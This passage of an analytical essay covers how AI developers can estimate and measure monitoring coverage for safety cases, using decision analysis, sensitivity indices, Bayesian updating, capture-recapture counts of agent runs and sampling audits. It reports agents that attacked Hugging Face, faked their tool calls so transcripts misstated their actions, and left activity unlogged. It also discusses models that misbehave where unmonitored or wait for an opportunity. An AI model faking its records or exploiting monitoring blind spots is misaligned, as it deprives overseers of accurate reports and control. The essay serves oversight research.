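Two-way tables become unwieldy with four uncertain inputs. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents Robust Decision Making, a method for policy under deep uncertainty. Analysts run a plan through many possible futures, rather than starting from a best-estimate one, and look at where the plan does badly.

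The most important step here is scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes it as defining scenarios by the sets of future conditions in which a policy fails to meet its goals. An algorithm searches the results for a few simple rules that cover most of the failures, such as "low rainfall and high demand" for a water plan.

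A small version for the invented developer might try three values for the chance of an attempt (1%, 2% and 4%), five each for coverage and the response rate (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), and five for recall (0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9). Of the 375 combinations, 243 exceed the 1% limit.

| Chance of an attempt | Combinations tried | Combinations that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125 | 0 |
| 2% | 125 | 118 |
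| 4% | 125 | 125 |

At 1% the plan is safe without oversight, and at 4% it fails even when coverage, recall and the response rate are all 0.9. Oversight changes the outcome only in the middle row, where the plan fails whenever any of the three is 0.5 or less, however high the other two are. These cases make up 109 of the 118 failures.

The count of 243 out of 375 depends on which values the analyst chose to try, and nobody has claimed that they are equally likely, so it should not be read as a 65% chance of failure. The useful result is the rule, because it identifies the conditions the developer needs to rule out or prepare for. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, likewise argues that the method lets decision-makers devise hedges against the failures it finds. For instance, if the response rate is low because harm happens faster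 than staff can react, the developer could add a classifier that blocks the action.

The search can only find failures that the model can represent, and a formula with one number for coverage cannot represent a surface the company has missed. To find such failures, an analyst would have to give each surface its own coverage value and include surfaces the company might have missed.

### Which conservative value to use

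None of these methods settles what the developer should do when the limit still lies inside the range. Manski discusses two rules for choosing without probabilities. Under maximin, the developer chooses the option with the best worst case. Under minimax regret, the developer chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest.

The invented developer accepts a risk of up to 1%, which implies that it values deployment at 1% of the loss the harm would cause. If that value is one unit, the harm is a loss of 100 units. With zero coverage, deployment gains one unit and loses two on average, for a net loss of one. With complete coverage, the net gain is 0.44 units. Maximin favours holding the model back because that avoids the possible loss. Minimax regret does too, because holding back forgoes at most 0.44 units, while deploying could lose a full unit.

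Manski also finds that minimax regret often favours splitting a population between two treatments. For the developer, that would mean using the model on about 31% of its tasks, which limits the regret to 0.31 units either way. Splitting works if the risk falls in proportion to use, but it's a bad idea if the model is waiting for one good opportunity to do something irreversible, because it may find that opportunity among those tasks.

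Both rules treat zero coverage as a serious possibility, and a developer may reasonably object that its monitors have some effect. Industries with more experience of accidents have faced the same objection, and many limit how much credit human response can receive.

### Credit limits in process safety

*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that a chemical plant operator in a well-designed system fails to respond correctly to an alarm. It allows a figure as low as 0.01 only where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and monitors and reviews those arrangements.

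The limit also applies to the alarm and operator together. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a plant that claims to reduce a risk by more than a factor of ten this way must treat the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a more demanding standard. A tenfold reduction corresponds to a 0.1 probability of failure. In example calculations from *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, the hardware alone contributes 0.045 with an ordinary control system, nearly half of that limit, and 0.024 with safety-rated equipment.

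The invented developer's response rate of 0.9 matches HSE's typical figure, but its reviewers have a harder job than alarm operators. HSE cites guidance that safety-related alarms should stay on view, take priority over other alarms and have a simple written response that the operator is trained in. A reviewer reading a long agent transcript has to decide whether anything is wrong, often with a backlog waiting. A response rate of 0.9 therefore looks more like an upper limit than a cautious estimate. If the true figure were below 0.625, the projection would fail even with full coverage.

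The developer's oversight as a whole reduces risk by a factor of only 2.8, from 2% to 0.70%, so capping the reduction at a factor of ten wouldn't change its conclusion. The cap would affect developers who claim that oversight stops almost everything. With a 1% risk limit, a developer held to that cap could deploy a model only if the chance that it attempts serious harm were 10% or less.

Some practitioners are stricter. According to Process Improvement Institute (2011), a consultancy, some companies give human response no credit, partly because they find it troublesome to measure the error rate at a site. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* is by a former HSE inspector who worked on the principle that the safety of a major hazard must not depend on a person responding to an alarm.

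### Layers that fail together

Developers can also overstate their protection by treating layers of oversight that share a weakness as independent. Guidance on human reliability from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns against multiplying the probabilities of four human failures, each 0.1, to get 0.0001 without checking whether the failures are linked. The same crew may misread the situation once and then get every later step wrong.

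The guidance suggests that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about 0.00001, because it is hard to rule out rare causes such as a heart attack. If one action has already failed, it expects the probability that the next one fails to be:

- 3 to 10 times its independent value, for low to moderate dependence
- 0.1 to 0.5, for high dependence
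- more than 0.5, for very high dependence, and 1 if the dependence is complete

EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, uses similar values. Its *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) gives conditional probabilities of about 0.05, 0.15, 0.5 and 1 for low, moderate, high and complete dependence.

Suppose the invented developer adds a second AI monitor, also with a recall of 0.8. If the two monitors fail independently, together they miss 4% of the harmful actions they examine, and break-even coverage falls from 69% to 58%. If their failures are highly dependent, so that the second monitor misses half of what the first one missed, together they miss 10%, and break-even coverage is 62%. If the second monitor misses everything the first one missed, break-even coverage stays at 69%. For monitors built on closely related models, the developer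 should probably assume high dependence unless it can show that they fail more independently.

These numbers came from control rooms, so they are only rough guides for AI monitors. Even for control rooms, EPRI says none of the approaches to setting minimum values rests on objective evidence. Its informal survey received seven responses from six utilities. Some used no minimum, and others set minimums for combined failures as low as one in two million.

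Minimum values can also cause problems. EPRI describes a simple, well-trained task that operators have many hours to complete. Standard methods can still make this task look like an important contributor to the risk of core damage, which can draw attention away from more useful repairs. A later NRC method starts by identifying the relationships between two failures that could make one depend on the other, which is more informative than choosing a minimum value.

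EPRI proposes finding the critical value at which the decision would change and asking whether that value is reasonable, instead of arguing over the right minimum. This is the same break-even test as before. The invented developer doesn't have to defend a precise conservative figure for coverage if it can show that coverage below 69% is implausible.

### Does zero credit make every case fail?

The strictest policy would set c to zero wherever nobody has measured it. Safety cases could still pass under this policy. At zero coverage the risk is a, so a case passes if the developer can show that the model is very unlikely to attempt serious harm or too weak to succeed. The developer can also claim credit for a sandbox or a blocking classifier if it has tested them, just as chemical companies that give operators no credit can still rely on automatic shutdowns.

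The objection will become stronger as models improve. DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the abilities needed for dangerous scheming depends less on monitoring, although it too has a premise about ordinary oversight. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that the developer is working to introduce many of the capabilities that could undermine such a case, and recommends asking how long a case remains valid and why. Once the case is no longer valid, a developer with no credit for oversight may have nothing else to rely on.

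A developer should therefore get no credit for oversight of a surface until someone measures coverage there. If the hypothetical developer had checked monitoring on its coding tool but not on its evaluations, it could claim full coverage of the tool and none of the evaluations. If half of all harmful attempts would come from evaluations, its case would fail, and it could fix this by putting a monitor on evaluations and checking that it runs. It would have no incentive to do so under a policy that gave no credit even for measured coverage, or one that accepted the assumed 90%.

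## How can uncertainty about coverage enter the forecast?

Break-even coverage is the amount of oversight a developer needs. Estimating how likely the developer is to have that much requires putting probabilities on coverage. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, which leaves a decision-maker asking how confident to be in them. Attaching a probability to a claim answers that question, and can help a developer see which of its doubts matter most.

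Suppose the invented developer thinks there is a 70% chance that it examines 90% of harmful actions, as it assumed, and a 30% chance that it has overlooked something large and examines only 20%. Recall and the response rate stay at 0.8 and 0.9.

For one irreversible act, the yearly risk is 0.70% at the higher coverage and 1.71% at the lower. The average, weighted by the probability of each coverage level, is 1.01%, just over the developer's limit of 1%. A developer that used only the more likely coverage level would have estimated the risk at 0.70% and gone ahead.

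If the developer had put the chance of low coverage at 29% instead of 30%, the average would have been just under the 1% limit. Nobody can estimate that chance to the nearest percentage point, so the fair conclusion is that the risk is about at the limit.

### Why a best guess understates the risk

Mean coverage in this example is 69%. For a single act, the developer could have put 69% into the formula and got the same 1.01%, because risk falls linearly as coverage rises. Using the mean doesn't work for a threat that succeeds only if oversight misses every attempt in a series.

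| Coverage | Chance of missing all ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 69% (the mean) | 0.10% |
| 70% chance of 90%, 30% chance of 20% | 6.3% |

The averaged chance of 6.3% is about 60 times the chance at mean coverage and more than 2,000 times the chance at 90% coverage, the figure the developer would probably have published. Nearly all of the 6.3% comes from the low-coverage case, which contributes 30% of 21%.

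The chance of missing all n attempts is higher when averaged over the possible values of coverage, k, than when calculated at mean coverage. This is because (1 − k)^n is a convex function of k when n is 2 or more, so a straight line between any two points on its curve lies above the curve. The average of the two outcomes is on the line, while the outcome at average coverage is on the curve below it. This is known as Jensen's inequality. With two attempts, the gap is exactly the variance of k. The averaged chance of missing both is 30.7%, against 25.3% at mean coverage. The gap grows quickly in relative terms as attempts are added.

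Multiplying by the 2% chance that the model attempts anything gives a yearly risk from the series of 0.13% instead of 0.002%. Both are below this developer's 1% limit, so its decision wouldn't change. A developer with a limit of 0.01% would make the wrong decision if it relied on the 0.002% figure.

Accounting for uncertainty about coverage can raise or lower the risk estimate. If one success is enough and the company lets the model continue after each catch, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 99.9% at mean coverage and 99.1% when averaged over the possible coverage values. But developers mostly cite monitoring as protection against harm that requires a long undetected run, and for that kind of harm a best-guess coverage figure can badly understate the risk.

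### Asking the people who run the monitors

Without a measurement, the developer can get the 70% figure by questioning people who know the system, using a procedure called structured expert elicitation. The Delphi method was the model for such procedures. Its experts answer in several rounds and see anonymous feedback between rounds, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses IDEA, a modified version of the Delphi method, to estimate how much AI helps attackers. Experts estimate alone, discuss their answers, and revise them before the analysts combine the results. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence. For example, an engineer might put coverage between 20% and 95%, guess 85%,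 and be 80% sure of the range.

Analysts can also test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. In the Classical Model, described in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, experts also answer calibration questions whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, which defends the method, cites a check, across 62 studies, that set the weights using some calibration questions and tested them on the others.

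This approach suits estimates of coverage. A developer could ask its staff what share of last month's coding traffic the monitor read, look up the answer, and give the most weight to whoever came closest. But someone who knows the coding monitors well may know nothing about the contractors' platforms. If Anthropic had polled its staff in February 2026 about the filters on those platforms, it might well have got a confident but wrong answer.

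The harder problem is that the people who know the monitors usually built them or are responsible for them. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, separate errors of reasoning from motivational biases, in which self-interest, social pressure or the organisation distorts a judgement, sometimes without the expert noticing. They consider every motivational bias hard to correct, whereas analysts can correct some errors of reasoning by explaining the logic.

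After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The fleet lost two Shuttles in 135 flights.

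Both groups worked inside the programme, so excluding insiders would have excluded the better estimate. Similarly, the engineer who maintains the logging may give a more honest coverage figure than the executive who signs the risk report. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend using several experts with different points of view, splitting the question into parts, and having experts place hypothetical bets against the outcome they want. An outsider's guess is a useful check, but outsiders usually know too little about a company's surfaces for their guesses to replace the staff's estimates.

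Experts can also be too pessimistic. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that they may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. After the summer of 2026, anyone asked about coverage would have several such failures in mind.

Some researchers use language models as simulated experts because people with the right knowledge are scarce. One risk model can take them up to a month of part-time work. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call this use of language models circular, since the estimates come from the same kind of system being assessed. Their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draws on a workshop of 22 experts. The objection is particularly strong here because the question is how well people are watching such systems.

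### Running the forecast thousands of times

Analysts can easily average two possible values for coverage by hand, but with four uncertain inputs they usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a distribution of risk.

Suppose the developer keeps its two values for coverage but draws each of the other inputs uniformly from a range: 1% to 3% for the chance of an attempt, 0.7 to 0.9 for recall, and 0.8 to 1 for the response rate. The mean risk from one act is still 1.01%, but the risk exceeds the limit in about 37% of draws. That share is about 13% when coverage is 90% and about 92% when coverage is 20%.

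A mean can be even more misleading than this. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) runs a similar calculation for the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. A few enormous values pull the mean up to 27 million, even though there is a 52% chance of fewer than one. A developer should therefore report the spread as well as the mean.

The simulation can also show which input contributes most to the uncertainty. A first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance in the result that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned one input exactly. For the invented developer, the indices are:

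| Input | Uncertainty | Share of the variance in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9 (70% chance) or 0.2 (30% chance) | 65% |
| Chance of an attempt | 1% to 3% | 26% |
| Recall | 0.7 to 0.9 | 2% |
| Response rate | 0.8 to 1 | 1% |

The remaining 6% comes from interactions, since the effect of coverage depends on the other inputs. Recall ranks low because the developer gave it a narrow range, not because it matters little. If that range is too narrow, the ranking will be wrong.

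### When coverage is lowest where misbehaviour is likeliest

These shares only make sense if the inputs are independent. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) explains that independence allows Sobol indices to divide the variance cleanly. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), analysts can still calculate the indices for dependent inputs but cannot read them as percentages of the variance.

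Jackson and colleagues write that most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Accounting for correlations takes work, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45.

An attempt is probably more likely where coverage is lower. A company that has overlooked a surface has probably also put fewer restrictions on it, and a model that detects that it is unmonitored may be more likely to misbehave. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 1.4% if coverage is 90% and 3.4% if coverage is 20%. The average chance is still 2%, and mean coverage is still 69%. But the risk from one act rises from 1.01%, the figure an analyst would get by drawing the two inputs independently, to 1.22%, because attempts are now more likely when coverage is low.

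The correlation also makes the Sobol ranking of the inputs unreliable. In this version, knowing either the coverage or the chance of an attempt reveals the other. With recall and the response rate fixed, each of these two inputs therefore has a Sobol index of 100%, for an absurd total of 200%. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) studies an alternative from game theory that divides the joint contribution among the inputs, so the total is always 100%. Here it would give 50% to each, but that doesn't tell the developer whether low coverage causes the misbehaviour, which the developer would need to know before spending money on monitors.

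Analysts can build the dependence into the simulation instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests adding a shared cause that affects several inputs, or a copula, a function that links inputs without changing their individual distributions. Its cyber example omits copulas for simplicity, and the paper acknowledges that some likely correlations are missing. For oversight, the natural shared cause is the surface on which an attempt occurs. The simulation would first draw a surface, then use that surface's coverage and likelihood of misbehaviour.

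### What a clean record teaches

Developers often start with a guess about their models and then revise it because monitoring has found nothing. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside reader's account of Anthropic's August report, finds this pattern in many of the report's claims and summarises it as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence." This is correct by Bayes' rule, but the strength of the evidence depends on how likely monitoring would be to find nothing if the model were misbehaving.

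Take the invented developer's 2% as the chance that its model is misbehaving, and suppose a misbehaving model would have made ten harmful attempts last year. Each attempt produces a flag with probability c × r. (The response rate doesn't matter here, because a late flag still spoils the record.) If there were no flags, Bayes' rule gives

chance of misbehaviour = 0.02q / (0.02q + 0.98)

where q is the chance that ten attempts produce no flag.

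| Coverage | Chance of no flags from ten attempts | Chance of misbehaviour after a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0003% | 0.000006% |
| 20% | 17% | 0.36% |
| 0.2% | 98% | 1.97% |
| 70% chance of 90%, 30% chance of 20% | 5.2% | 0.11% |

At 90% coverage, the clean year practically rules out this kind of misbehaviour. At 0.2%, the rate at which Anthropic sampled some of its internal traffic in July, the developer learns almost nothing from it and should still forecast about 2%. A model that made no attempts last year because it was waiting for a better opportunity would also leave a clean record, whatever the coverage.

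If the model did misbehave all year without a flag, coverage was almost certainly 20%, because ten attempts would almost never all go unnoticed at 90%. The 0.11% in the last row therefore comes almost entirely from the low-coverage case. When the developer estimates whether it would stop such a model next year, it should use the chance of a miss at 20% coverage, which is 0.86, and not the average of 0.50. Misbehavior and coverage were independent inputs before the clean record was taken into account, but that record makes them dependent.

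A blind spot shared by all the checks further limits what a developer can learn from a clean record. If there is a 10% chance that such a blind spot exists, a misbehaving model has at least a 10% chance of never being flagged. The developer therefore can't lower its 2% estimate of the chance of misbehaviour below about 0.2%, even after decades without a flag. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* makes the same allowance for searches that might systematically fail to recognise a civilisation.

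*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) observes that a run of successful tests may mean that the software rarely fails or that the test's error detector is missing failures. Assessors need other evidence to rule out the second explanation. A few early failures can help, because they show that the test results aren't perfectly correlated. Similarly, a monitoring record with a few confirmed incidents can be more informative than one with none, because it shows that the monitor can raise an alarm.

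*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) aims to provide statistical guarantees about failures that testing hasn't yet revealed, even when the system that labels failures makes mistakes. It has to impose a condition to rule out failures that testing would never detect. Failures on a surface without a monitor go undetected in the same way, however many clean logs come from other surfaces.

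### Choosing the most pessimistic prior

Bayes' rule requires a starting distribution, or prior, and a developer may not be able to defend one in full. Assessors of safety-critical software have developed conservative Bayesian inference for this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs that have good evidence behind them, then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

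Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the answer for software that has handled k demands without failing. If X is the unknown chance of failure per demand, the chance that the software will handle the next m demands is

E[(1 − X)^(m + k)] / E[(1 − X)^k]

Salako and Muhammad find the prior that makes this ratio smallest. It consists of a few isolated points, which nobody would sincerely believe, and they treat it as a pessimistic reading of the evidence.

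To apply this to oversight, let a demand be one agent task and a failure be a harmful one. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that at most 1 task in 100,000 is harmful and says nothing about the other 5%. It ran 100,000 tasks last year and found no harm. Only the tasks it examined count as evidence. If it chose those at random and its monitor recognises every harmful task it reads, the worst-case results are:

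| Share of tasks examined | Tasks examined | Worst-case chance that the next task is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 1.0 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.9 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20 in 100,000 |
| None | 0 | 5,000 in 100,000 |

The worst prior assigns the unexplained 5% to a rate of harm just low enough to have escaped notice. If the developer has examined 1,000 tasks, that rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the developer has examined none, the prior assigns the 5% to certain harm, which is extreme, but the developer has offered no evidence against it.

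Even a sample of 1,000 helps a great deal in this example, mainly because the developer was already 95% confident. Work on self-driving cars has also used prior confidence to reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain that establishing very low accident rates through road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles. They use conservative Bayesian inference to include engineers' prior knowledge without adding optimism. The prior confidence still needs its own supporting evidence, and if it comes from the staff who run the monitors, it will include their bias.

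Two further limits matter for AI. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software tested. AI developers replace their models every few months. The table also treats tasks as independent. Salako and Muhammad report from earlier work that small departures from independence can have a significant impact, and when copies of one model share a flaw, their failures are far from independent.

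A developer can increase its confidence as it gathers supporting evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles in stages and uses the safe operation of each stage to justify the next. An AI company could do the same with agents if it examined the early tasks closely. This wouldn't protect the company from a model that behaves well until the last stage.

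### When measuring coverage is worth the cost

A developer with limited time has to choose between measuring coverage, testing the monitor's recall, and studying the model's intentions. Sobol indices rank coverage first, but they measure each input's effect on the estimate, not on the developer's decision. Value of information measures how much better that decision would be, on average, if the developer learned more about an input before making it. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) recommends ranking inputs this way because the measure is easy to interpret.

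As before, let deployment be worth one unit and the harm be a loss of 100. With its current beliefs, the developer would lose 0.006 units on average by deploying, so it holds the model back and gains nothing. If it could learn its true coverage first, there is a 70% chance that it would find that coverage is 90%, deploy, and gain 0.296 units on average. Otherwise it would hold the model back. Knowing coverage is therefore worth 0.7 × 0.296, or 0.21 units, about a fifth of the value of deployment.

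With the simulation's ranges, knowing the chance of an attempt would be worth 0.12 units, knowing recall 0.03 and knowing the response rate 0.02. The chance of an attempt is also much harder to find out than coverage, because it depends on what a model would do in circumstances that may never have arisen. Measuring coverage is a much better use of effort.

These figures assume perfect knowledge, so they are upper limits on what a real measurement is worth, as *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) explains. An audit that identified the correct one of the two coverage values 90% of the time would be worth 0.165 units, about four fifths of the maximum. *Value of Information* (2017) defines the net benefit of collecting data as the information's value minus the cost of collecting it, so the developer should commission the audit if it costs less than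 0.165 units.

Measuring coverage has no value if no result would change the decision. If deployment were worth two units instead of one, the developer would accept a risk of up to 2% and would deploy at either coverage level. Coverage would still account for 65% of the variance in the developer's estimate, but learning it wouldn't affect the choice. Measurement also has no value for a developer that intends to deploy regardless of what the audit finds.

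### Scoring a forecast that depends on oversight

Forecasters usually show they are reliable by building a record. Analysts judge that record with proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists the Brier and logarithmic scores as examples. The Brier penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

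The choice of scoring rule matters for rare disasters. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, rather than its square, is improper because a forecaster who believes that a disaster has a 1% chance would minimise the average penalty by saying 0%.

A projection that assumes oversight is a conditional forecast, such as "the yearly risk is 0.70% if coverage is 90%." Evaluators usually score such a forecast only if its condition is met. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that if the original scoring rule is strictly proper, this approach rewards forecasts that are correct for the conditions that occur. But if coverage is really 20%, the developer's 0.70% is never tested, and writing 0.07% instead would not have affected its record.

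If nobody measures coverage, nobody can tell whether the forecast's condition was met, or whether the forecast should be scored at all. The developer can then count a year without harm as a success for the forecast, but decide after an accident that coverage must have been below 90% and the forecast didn't apply. To prevent this, someone has to record coverage before the outcome is known.

Even when a forecast's condition is met, the forecast may reveal little about what the condition causes. The same paper distinguishes forecasts that correctly predict what we would observe when the condition holds from those that correctly predict what would happen if someone brought it about. Companies that reach 90% coverage may be more careful in other ways too, so a forecast that is right about them could be wrong about what would happen if a careless company bought more monitoring.

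Forecasts of rare harms also take a long time to score. Ten years without harm would be 93% likely at a yearly risk of 0.70% and 84% likely at 1.71%, so they would be only weak evidence for the lower figure. Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem for AI risk models generally, since the disasters that could validate the models are the ones they are meant to prevent. They suggest validating parts of a model separately.

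Analysts can quickly score the coverage part of a forecast. The developer's staff could estimate the probability that coverage on a given surface is at least 90%, and someone else could then measure it. If coverage turned out to be 20%, a person who had given a probability of 70% would receive a Brier penalty of 0.49, and a person who had given 99% would receive 0.98.

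## How can unknown coverage be measured?

A company can't calculate the share of activity it examines until it knows how much activity there is. It can't get that total from its monitoring log, because the log contains only what reached the monitor.

Measuring coverage involves first listing all activity, then tracing harmful actions from the monitor to the person who stops them. In the invented example, the developer assumed k was 0.648 and needs it to be at least 0.5 to keep the yearly risk within its 1% limit.

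### Listing the activity

The company first has to choose what to count. A convenient unit is the run, which is everything one agent does between launch and shutdown. Each subagent counts as a separate run. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026, so the list of runs has to come from automatic records.

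The company can compare its monitoring log with records that other systems keep for their own purposes.

| Record | Runs it can reveal | Runs it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute use | Runs on the company's own model servers | Runs on another provider's servers |
| Billing | Runs on rented servers or outside APIs | Internal use that nobody charges for |
| Credentials | Runs under a key that the monitoring log doesn't contain | Several agents behind one shared key |
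| Network traffic | Machines that contact a model server or the internet unexpectedly | Work that stays on one machine |

If the model servers generated 10 billion tokens last week and the monitoring log accounts for 8.5 billion, someone has to find out where the other 15% came from. Equal totals wouldn't prove that the log is complete, since it might count some runs twice and omit others. Matching the records run by run avoids this problem and shows which surfaces the missing runs came from.

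Some developers are better prepared for this than others. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came out of a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR noted that developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal compute use.

The comparison is most useful when the agents can't alter the second record. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because containers had reset or runs had ended early. The agents had also learned to fake their tool calls, so the commands in roughly 7% of the reviewed transcripts didn't match what the agents had done. A network log kept outside the agents' environment would be harder to falsify.

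### Estimating what every list misses

Even a careful search can miss runs, as Anthropic's first search of its evaluation transcripts did. A second, independent list can fill gaps in the first, and the overlap between the two gives a rough estimate of how many runs are on neither. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

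Suppose a developer's first inventory contains 800 agent runs and its second contains 500, and 400 runs appear on both. The first inventory therefore contains 80% of the runs on the second. If the second is a fair cross-section of all runs, the first contains 80% of those too, and the total is

N = 800 × 500 / 400 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 900 different runs, so another 100 or so runs are on neither list. A monitor limited to the first list covers 80% of all runs, with a 95% interval from about 76% to 83%.

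Both lists have to cover the same period, and the developer has to match their entries correctly. If it failed to match 40 of the shared runs because they had different names in two systems, the overlap would be 360 and coverage would appear to be 72%.

Lists that miss the same runs cause a more dangerous error, because they make coverage look too high. For example, both lists might depend on the company's standard launch software, so an agent started from an engineer's private script would appear on neither. Suppose there were 300 such runs on top of the 1,000. The overlap would be the same, so the developer would still calculate 80% coverage. True coverage would be 800 out of 1,300, or 62%, which is below the 69% the developer needs.

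The developer can calculate how strong this dependence would have to be to change its conclusion. The second inventory contains half of the runs in the first. If it contained only 28% of the runs missing from the first, about 250 runs would be in neither inventory, rather than 100, and coverage would fall to the break-even level of 69%. Staff who know how the two systems collect their data can judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

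Dependence between lists can also make coverage look too low. For example, a list of alerts about unrecognised agents would consist mostly of runs that the first inventory had missed. A third list from a different kind of record helps to expose both overestimates and underestimates, but adding lists cannot reveal runs that leave no trace in any of them.

### Auditing a random sample

Even if the developer merges its two inventories and connects the monitor to every source of runs it has found, it still needs to check that the monitor examines those runs. An auditor can draw runs at random from the merged inventory and look for the monitor's verdict on each. A sample drawn from the monitoring log would leave out any runs the monitor missed.

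The auditor should sample each surface separately and draw a larger share of runs from the dangerous ones than their share of traffic. In the earlier example, evaluations make up 10% of the developer's traffic but half of its expected harmful attempts. A simple random sample of 300 runs would contain only about 30 evaluations, so the auditor draws 300 runs from each surface instead. Suppose the monitor examined all 300 coding runs but only 210 of the 300 evaluation runs. Weighted by danger, coverage is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 70%, or 85%, whereas weighting by traffic would give 97%.

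The exact binomial interval shows how much these samples can establish. If x of n sampled runs went unexamined, the upper end of the 95% interval is the miss rate p at which x or fewer misses would have a 2.5% chance:

sum over i from 0 to x of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.025

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from n. The lower end is the rate that would give a 2.5% chance of x or more misses. For evaluations, this gives coverage between 64% and 75%. If the auditor had checked only 30 evaluations and found that the monitor had examined 21, the interval would run from 51% to 85%.

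If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so if the audit finds no misses, it puts an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate for coding runs, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the one-sided limit is roughly 3/n for n tests. (The upper end of the two-sided interval is 1.2%.) To claim a miss rate below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 tests without a miss.

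The tests also have to be independent. If all 300 coding runs had come from ten jobs, and each job's runs were either all monitored or all unmonitored, the auditor would have only ten independent tests. Ten tests with no misses are consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

An audit of this kind would quantify Anthropic's claim that its offline monitoring now covers most other internal agent use. It should also take fairly little time and money, because the auditor only has to establish that the monitor examined a run. Judging what happened in the run takes much more of both. METR and Redwood's analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board took six days on site instead of the planned two, and Charnock and colleagues put the cost of AI assistance at roughly $400,000.

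Random audits are much less useful for measuring recall, because harmful actions are rare. If one transcript in 10,000 contains a harmful action, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from key parts of the training and testing of Mythos Preview. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that didn't rely on the AI monitors' scores, and found few important cases that the monitors had missed. This is reassuring about common failures, but it provides little evidence about a kind of sabotage that might occur twice a year.

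### Following synthetic cases to the end

To measure recall on rare harms, the developer has to supply the harmful cases itself. It can insert synthetic transcripts into ordinary traffic, keep a separate record of them, and track what happens to each.

Testing on known cases can reveal failures that ordinary statistics miss. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) tested a monitoring method on 120 artificial bundles of financial audit documents. The 100 errors injected into them were statistically indistinguishable from clean baselines. The paper notes that this can be shown only when the ground truth is known.

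Suppose the invented developer inserts 200 synthetic cases into traffic that its monitor examines.

| Stage | Cases remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor examines the case | 200 | |
| The monitor flags it | 180 | 90% |
| The filter keeps the flag | 144 | 80% |
| A reviewer recognises the harm and escalates it | 130 | 90% |
| Staff respond before the harm would be complete | 117 | 90% |

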